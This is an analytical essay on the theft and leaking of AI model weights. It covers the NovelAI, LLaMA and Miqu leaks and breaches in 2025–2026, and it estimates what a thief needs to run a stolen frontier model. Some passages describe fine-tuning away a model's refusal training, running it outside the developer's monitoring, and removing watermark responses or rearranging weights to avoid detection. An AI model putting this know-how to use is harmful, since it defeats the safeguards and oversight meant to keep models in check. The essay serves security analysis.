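The company survived and kept developing new models, which the leak did not contain. Within two years of the 2022 theft, NovelAI published the weights of its oldest anime model, one of those stolen, for research and personal use. They were online by September 2024, when a user proposed a correction to the description in TheFresh's *Update README.md* (2024). The release is not a complete program, and users who need the remaining parts have to copy them from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

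### LLaMA: on a laptop within a week

LLaMA leaked without a break-in. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 as a family of models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta's paper reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model ten times its size, on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor (quoted in Willison, 2023, *24th February 2023*). Meta published the code for running the models but gave the weights only to researchers it had approved case by case. Each of them received a complete copy, so one careless recipient could expose the weights.

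On Friday, 3 March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, and copies soon spread across file-sharing networks. According to CyberScoop, someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page asking the company to add the link. A Meta spokesperson defended sharing such models with researchers, saying they could help evaluate them.

The next day a user named David Rose wrote that he had "finally finished" the download and had loaded the smallest version, with 7 billion weights, in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reprints his post. Getting the model running took about one day, much of it apparently spent downloading the file.

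A card with that much memory was expensive, but volunteers soon made it unnecessary. Meta had stored each weight in two bytes, so 7 billion of them took up 14 gigabytes, not counting the program's working space. Rounding each weight to one of 16 values, a form of quantisation, cuts this to about 3.5 gigabytes but makes the answers somewhat worse. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that rounded the weights this way and ran the model on an ordinary laptop without a separate graphics card.

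Fine-tuned versions followed almost at once. LLaMA had learned to continue a text and was poor at following instructions, so researchers at Stanford trained a version to follow them, called Alpaca, which they announced on 13 March. This was ten days after the leak, but Stanford could have obtained the weights legitimately, in which case the count should start in February and comes to 17 days. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. The article remarks on the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules.

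Alpaca suggests that adapting a language model takes far less time and money than creating one. It is weaker evidence about whether outsiders could keep a leaked model up to date on their own. Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download in July 2023, so outsiders never needed to build a successor from the leaked files.

### Mistral: recognised by its prompt format

Around 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unexplained language model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Gao's *Where does Miqu come from?* (2024) recounts that users found a clue to its origin in its prompt format, which pointed to Mistral. A prompt format is the set of markers that a program places around a user's message to show where it begins and ends. Developers choose these markers fairly freely, so an unusual match is informative for the same reason as the copied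 errors in Hytera's radios.

VentureBeat reported speculation that Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, since it often released models with little explanation. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote instead that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model (reprinted in TechBriefly, 2024). Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 so that the company could start working quickly with a few chosen customers. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had helped to identify the culprit. He also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the leak was closer to a breach of trust than to the theft of a guarded secret.

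By the time of his statement, users had been running the model for up to three days. Someone probably ran it almost immediately, because the files were already compressed for home use and existing programs could handle models built on Llama 2. In the early tests that The Decoder described, the leaked model usually equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model that Mistral had released openly. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, which was available only as a paid service. These tests were probably rough, because it would be odd for a rounded copy of an older model to be better than the company's newer product.

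Compression made the model easy to run but worse as a starting point for further work. Developers normally fine-tune from the full-precision weights, and nobody can recover the digits that rounding removed. A company that gives customers only compressed copies therefore limits the damage from a leak, though not by much if the customers mainly want to use the model as it is.

### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

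Reports of thefts from AI companies have continued, but none of those below amounts to a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights.

Suno, which makes a music generator, confirmed a breach that it had discovered in November 2025. It said the breach primarily involved outdated source code that it no longer used, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. In March 2026 a packaging error led Anthropic to publish about 500,000 lines of source code, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code belonged to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which sends a user's request to a model on Anthropic's servers. Someone with the code can therefore see in detail how the tool works but still needs a model to run it with.

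The hardest case to assess is Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers and suffered two breaches in October 2026. It notified customers of the second on 9 November (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). According to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026), a criminal group stole billing information and credentials in the first breach. In the second, intruders went through an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran their own program and obtained "datasets and other AI-related data". That phrase is too vague to show whether they took any weights. Either way, a company like Fireworks is an attractive target because it may hold models that many different customers have adapted for their own use.

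Most of the official concern in 2026 has been about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six AI companies based in China had done this on an industrial scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to do this. In distillation, the copier trains a different model without taking any files from the victim. It can maintain that model, but the model usually has only some of the original's abilities.

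### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no developer or government seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only modest evidence that no such theft has happened. NovelAI's and Meta's weights were available through public download links, and Mistral's model was on one of the most popular sites in the field. But an intelligence service could keep stolen weights as secret as any other stolen software.

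Even a thief who sold access to the model might escape notice. Investigators found AMSC's code by copying the software from Sinovel's turbines, but customers of an AI service see only the model's answers. If those answers resembled Claude's, the obvious explanation would now be distillation. To show that its weights were stolen, the victim would need more specific evidence, such as a watermark, an odd response to a rare input that only the original model also gives, or access logs from its own servers.

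The victim may also know about a theft and keep it quiet. AMSC suspected in 2010 that someone had tampered with its software, but it kept selling to Sinovel. An AI company might have similar commercial reasons for silence, and a government might want to keep quiet while it watches the thief for a while.

### What made the leaked models easy to run

The three leaks had much in common, and most of it helped the people who downloaded the files.

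| Leaked model | Already public | What the leak added | Size | First known to be running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI | Stable Diffusion's design, code and weights | Anime weights, hypernetworks and training code | Small enough for a card with 4 GB of memory | Within 2 days |
| LLaMA | The design and the code for running it | Weights | 7 to 65 billion weights | After about 1 day |
| Mistral's old model | Llama 2's design, code and weights | Retrained weights, already compressed | 70 billion weights | Within about 3 days |

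Knowing the model's design probably mattered most, and for the leaked models that knowledge either came with the weights or was already public. Someone with weights but no program has a long list of numbers in labelled blocks. The labels and the shape of each block reveal a good deal, such as how many layers the model has and how wide they are, but not everything the program does between one block and the next. In the fan controller described earlier, the weights 2, 1 and −120 are useless to a thief who doesn't know that the first goes with temperature and the second with humidity.

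The developer of a closed frontier model does not publish its full design or the code that runs it. A thief who got only the weights would have to reconstruct the missing parts, and NovelAI's case suggests that small mistakes in doing so can leave a model working but not quite right. Even with most of NovelAI's code, the volunteers needed several days to match all its settings. However, a capable thief would try to take the code too, as the NovelAI hackers did.

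The volunteers could also compare their results with the original, since anyone who paid for NovelAI could see what a correct picture looked like. A thief could do the same with a frontier model that the developer sells to the public, by sending the same questions to both copies. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so he would have to compare many answers instead of one picture. If the developer kept the model for internal use, he could not make this comparison and might not notice that his copy was performing worse than it should.

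The number of people involved also helped. When thousands try to run the same files, one of them is likely to have the right graphics card or know how to compress a model, and the rest can use that solution the same evening. A thief who wants to keep frontier weights secret cannot ask for help on a message board. Sinovel and Hytera hired their victims' engineers instead, and a state could assign its own. Both take longer than posting a link, but a small professional team may then get further than a crowd of hobbyists.

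Size is the most obvious difference, since no frontier model will fit on a laptop or a hobbyist's graphics card.

### What open-weight releases have changed

In 2022 and 2023 a leak could give the public a model that it had no legal way to obtain. Developers have since released so many strong models openly that a similar leak would attract much less attention. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. This open-weight model, which he could get without a leak, has twice as many weights as the LLaMA version that Meta had compared to GPT-3.

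These releases reduce the value of most stolen weights. A thief gains only what the stolen model can do that the best free model can't, and that advantage shrinks with every new release. Smaller companies' general-purpose models are therefore hardly worth the risk of stealing, and the frontier models of a few large developers have become the obvious targets.

Open releases also make stolen weights easier to use. LLaMA's first users had to write much of their own software, whereas engineers today can start from mature public programs for running very large models across many processors. They can also practise on open-weight models before any theft. If the stolen model resembles one of these in design, much of the preparation will already be done. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, open releases have spread absorptive capacity for AI models around the world, including to people who might later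 steal one.

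## What a thief would need to use a stolen frontier model

Nobody has documented how long a thief took to get a stolen frontier model running, but engineers have recorded how long they took with very large open-weight models. The best record is for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. According to the cloud provider Spheron, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. A self-funded company with no advance access was running it for users by the end of the day the weights were published.

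Besides the weights, a thief needs the architecture, the tokenizer, inference software, chips with enough memory, and people who can make all of this work together. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists only two prerequisites for abusing stolen weights: the architecture and computing power for inference. Sella Nevo, whose team did the research, told Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief would also need some understanding of machine learning. But he called all of these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

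### The architecture

The architecture is the series of calculations that turns an input into an answer. A weight file reveals only part of it, because a formula that has no weights of its own does not appear in the file. One example is the activation function, a simple formula that a model applies to the numbers inside its layers. Kuberwastaken's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a volunteer's guide to converting Kimi K3, reports that the model uses an unusual activation function with two fixed constants, 4 and 25. Moonshot published such details, but a thief with only the weights would have to guess them.

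In an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one commenter guessed that working out the architecture would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas it contained. The commenter said that getting Google's Gemma to work had taken a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty program to start from. Another commenter thought a thief could simply try the standard activation functions one by one and see which gave the best results.

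The thief's search will be much faster if he can test his guesses separately. If the file leaves ten choices open and each has five options, there are almost 10 million combinations. But if the model predicts ordinary text a little better each time he gets one choice right, he can settle them one by one in about 50 tests. If a single wrong choice turns every answer into gibberish, he would learn nothing from most of those tests. Language models often still work despite small errors, which would help the search but could also leave the thief with a slightly defective model that he mistakes for the real one.

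The upper guess seems much too high, since no developer has spent close to a million person-years designing an architecture. Kimi K3 contains several new ideas, but Kuberwastaken's list of how it differs from an earlier Moonshot model, which volunteers could already run, has only seven items. Closed developers may have moved further from published designs, and a thief would have to discover the differences himself.

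A thief who stole the weights would probably get the architecture too. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. The commenters also expected anyone able to steal the weights to get part of the code.

### The tokenizer and the prompt format

A model works on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into short pieces, or tokens, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. "Greenhouse" might become 4,821 for "green" and 917 for "house". Kimi K3's list has 163,840 entries. If a thief used the wrong list, the model's input would be scrambled, and so would its output.

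The tokenizer is easy to steal along with the rest because it is small. Kuberwastaken's copy is about 7 megabytes, and the weights are more than 200,000 times as large. A thief who missed the tokenizer could perhaps reconstruct its list of which number stands for which piece of text by studying which numbers the model predicts will follow which, much as a codebreaker solves a substitution cipher.

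The prompt format can cause more trouble. Kimi K3's format is so intricate that a program has to build the prompts. The developers of vLLM, a free inference program, wrote their own version of that program, and another that separates the model's reasoning, answers and requests to use tools (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). According to Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, most quality problems arise in this part of the system, although many people blame compression of the weights. Georgi Gerganov, who wrote llama.cpp, made a similar complaint in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in March, saying that what people see when they run a coding model at home is very probably "still broken in some subtle way".

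Baseten, which sells access to open models, could check its work with a test suite that Moonshot runs for this purpose. A thief would have to steal such tests or compare his copy with the original, as the volunteers did with NovelAI's model.

### Inference software

Inference software loads the weights, divides them among the chips and runs the calculations. Two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, can run many of the largest open-weight models, but supporting a new architecture still takes work. For example, most of Kimi K3's layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a separate record for every token. According to a preview by vLLM (2026), its developers therefore had to change how the program stores and reuses earlier parts of a conversation. They and their partners also wrote code for particular Nvidia and AMD chips.

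vLLM supported Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights, but that doesn't mean the work took a day. Moonshot had shared the architecture beforehand and contributed the first version of the code, and a basic system was already working five days before the release. SGLang's developers had similar help from the makers of Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026).

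Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* is better evidence, because the company had no such help from Moonshot. It downloaded the weights with everyone else on 27 July and had the model running that day on two machines with eight chips each. This setup could safely handle only two long sessions at a time. By 29 July Umans had a better one ready for production, and on 1 August it opened the model to all customers. However, Umans could use the code that vLLM and SGLang had just published, so its five days do not include the time needed to write software for a new architecture.

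Volunteers who preferred llama.cpp had no such code to start from. Kuberwastaken converted all the weights without error but warned readers that "nothing here runs yet", because llama.cpp did not support the architecture. Within about two days of the release, another user got the model running on a workstation using an unfinished addition to llama.cpp, according to *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp*. It produced 0.23 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take 36 minutes.

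A thief who also took the developer's inference software would be in much the same position as Umans and might need days. If the developer wrote that software for chips the thief cannot buy, such as those Google designs for itself, the thief would have to adapt it. AI agents can now do some of this work. *The PR you would have opened yourself* describes instructions that an agent follows to convert models from one widely used library to another, using the existing code as a reference. Without the developer's code, the agent would have no reference, and the job could take months.

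A second model stolen from the same developer might be much easier to use than the first. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it told users they could reuse their K2.5 set-up because the architecture was the same, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*.

### Chips with enough memory

The memory a model needs depends mostly on how many parameters it has and how many bits each one takes up. The weights of a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters would fill 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, or 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. The table shows how many Nvidia accelerators, the chips that do most AI work, it would take to hold them.

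| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips needed at 8 bits | Chips needed at 4 bits | Tested with Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 6 | 3 | Not listed |
| B300 | 288 GB | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The last column comes from vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to a real model with one trillion parameters. The guide lists a memory requirement of about 640 gigabytes in total. That is more than the 500 gigabytes needed for one trillion 4-bit weights, because some weights use more than 4 bits and the chips also need room for the conversations in progress. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion parameters for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so all one trillion have to stay in memory.

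The same calculation for Kimi K3 gives 1,400 gigabytes, and the files come to about 1,560. They barely fit into a machine with eight B300s, while with B200s the minimum is 16. NVIDIA's own instructions leave more room and specify 32 H200s. Developers of closed models do not publish how large those models are, but a thief could hold one as large as Kimi K3 in a single machine with eight B300s.

Someone with too few chips can keep most of the weights in slower memory, which is presumably how the workstation ran Kimi K3. A shortage of chips therefore prevents routine use but not a first run. A thief in that position might have to wait for hardware, as the Soviet bloc did before it could run IBM's software.

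### One copy or millions of users

A single machine can do a lot of work for a small group. Umans ran Kimi K3 on one machine with eight B300s and measured 552 tokens a second while it answered 16 requests at once. At that rate, it would produce about 48 million tokens, or 36 million words, a day. An intelligence service could do a lot of searching for flaws in other people's software with a few such machines.

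A public service that gave a million people 10,000 tokens each a day would have to produce about 116,000 tokens a second. Umans got at most 907 tokens a second from one B300 machine in a deliberately demanding test, so the service would need about 128 machines, or just over 1,000 chips, and more for busy hours. Ten million users would need ten times as many machines. A smaller model or an easier workload would reduce these numbers, but the thief would still need a data centre. The largest providers process far more tokens than this. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI was processing more than 40 trillion a day in the summer of 2026.

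Private use can also take a lot of chips. A thief who wanted the model to speed up his own AI research would need chips to run many copies at once, and more chips to run the experiments the copies proposed.

### Staff

Umans credits its quick start to the free software and to already having its own systems running. It handles a trillion tokens a week and had operated other very large models before, so it was well prepared to put a new one to use. A team that had never served a large model would have taken longer.

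Running a stolen model takes the skills of an inference company, which many people now have. The thief would not need to recruit the developer's staff the way Sinovel recruited AMSC's engineer.

### Running, adapting and replacing the model

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares weights with algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that developers use to improve AI systems. It concludes that someone with the weights can run and fine-tune the model immediately, without doing any research of their own. Insights don't provide a model to run, but they help a thief build one generation of models after another if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers.

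Fine-tuning can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and the developer can't monitor a thief who runs the model on his own machines. Fine-tuning every weight takes far more memory than running the model. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores each weight along with several numbers that guide its next change. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16,000 gigabytes, the memory of 56 B300s. Another method needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If the added set is 1 percent of the model's size, it needs about 160 gigabytes on top of the 500 for the original weights, which still fits easily in one machine.

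The weights alone are not enough to build a comparable successor from scratch, and even developers who give them away rarely release everything else needed to do so. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can run, from open-source models, which also come with the data and code needed to replicate them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe.

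Stolen weights would still help the thief build a successor. The thief could continue training from them, as Mistral did with Llama 2, or use the model to write training examples and code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, but how much they reveal is uncertain. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that they show little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them.

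Stealing weights gives the thief the model itself, whereas distillation gives him only an imitation.

A thief with only the weights could repair and adapt his copy but might have to steal again to get the next generation of the model. This may not matter much to him. Hytera used and extended Motorola's code for years, although its later attempt at an independent redesign failed.

### Do the usual limits on stolen technology apply?

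One view is that thieves of model weights avoid most of the limits that thieves of other technology have faced. Gilli and Gilli argued that stolen weapon designs help so little because the copier lacks tacit knowledge and an advanced industrial base. With weights, the developer has already done the difficult part, and the thief can benefit from its know-how without learning it. According to 2024 figures from RAND, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief could therefore have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for what the training cost.

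Banerjee takes the opposing view that a thief would still face other limits. He doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. He also thinks the weights teach a thief little about how to build the next model, and that selling them to other governments has limited value if free models are only a couple of months behind.

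Lack of know-how is the weakest of these objections if the thief only wants to run the model, since Umans needed less than a week. Getting enough chips is a serious obstacle for a thief who wants to compete for millions of customers, but a small one for a government that wants to run a few copies.

### How long the advantage would last

Obsolescence is easier to test, because several people have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla estimated a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

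The gap has not been closing as fast as some charts suggest. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't believe this, because the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. He was right, since Raschka still counted 93 days on that date.

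A thief who stole a model already on public sale would therefore have something better than the free alternatives for roughly three to seven months. Any time he spent getting it to run would come out of that lead. If he took 87 days, the most Sinovel could have taken, a 93-day lead would be nearly gone. If he took two years, like Hytera, the free models would by then be far better than his. The advantage would also be mostly limited to longer tasks, since, in Mozilla's judgment, open models can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, just as closed ones can.

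Falling costs further shorten the time a stolen model stays valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $500 million eight months later and $125 million after two years. Running comparable models has become cheaper too. Mozilla found an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on one index, at 30 percent of the price.

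These figures all start from the day a closed model goes on sale, but a thief might copy it earlier. If he did so six months before its release, a lead of three months would become nine. Banerjee himself thinks an unreleased model could be well worth stealing if it greatly speeds up AI research. In his example, a model that makes research five times as fast could help a trailing country overtake the leader. That would take a lot of chips, so the country would have to be fairly strong in AI already.

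Obsolescence also matters less to someone who wants to do harm. When Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models would make stolen weights less valuable, Nevo agreed that this was relevant to economic competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still advance the thief by years. But if a stolen model can help someone do something terrible, it is no safer when a better model comes out a few months later. The newer model might help defenders, for instance by finding software flaws before the thief does.

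So the second view is largely right about a thief who wants to sell access to a model that is already public, but much less convincing about a government that steals an unreleased model and needs it for only a few months.

### Would anyone recognise a stolen model?

If the thief offered the model to the public, the developer could probably identify it. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. If the response is six words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, the chance that another model would give the same six in the same order is one in a trillion trillion. To check, the developer would only have to open an account and type the phrase. The thief might remove the response by further training, but he would not know what to look for. Another model might also learn the response if it were trained on the original's answers, so the developer would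 have to keep the phrase out of ordinary use.

Investigators who got hold of the thief's files could compare the weights directly. Kuberwastaken published a digital fingerprint for each of the 2,760 blocks of weights in Kimi K3, so anyone can check whether a copy is exact. These fingerprints are useless once the thief has fine-tuned the model, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint of its block. Investigators could still recognize the copy, because most of its weights would remain close to the originals. Fine-tuning might move a weight from 0.412 to 0.415, for example, while the weights of two models trained separately from different random starting points don't match in this way. A careful thief could rearrange the weights without affecting the answers, but investigators could look for that too.

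Neither method works on a model that the thief runs in private, because outsiders can't send it the secret phrase or copy its files. The FBI could examine Sinovel's turbines in Massachusetts, but it could not search a foreign ministry's data centre. A sudden improvement in the thief's abilities would be weak evidence of theft, since a new open-weight model could explain it equally well.

The developer's best chance of discovering the theft is while the thief is copying the file. At 100 megabits a second, a 500-gigabyte file takes about 11 hours to copy. RAND considers the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders because it makes copying easier to notice. If the developer misses the transfer, it may have to rely on an informer or on its own government's spies. Even if it later finds the transfer in its logs, it cannot tell from them whether anyone ever ran the model.
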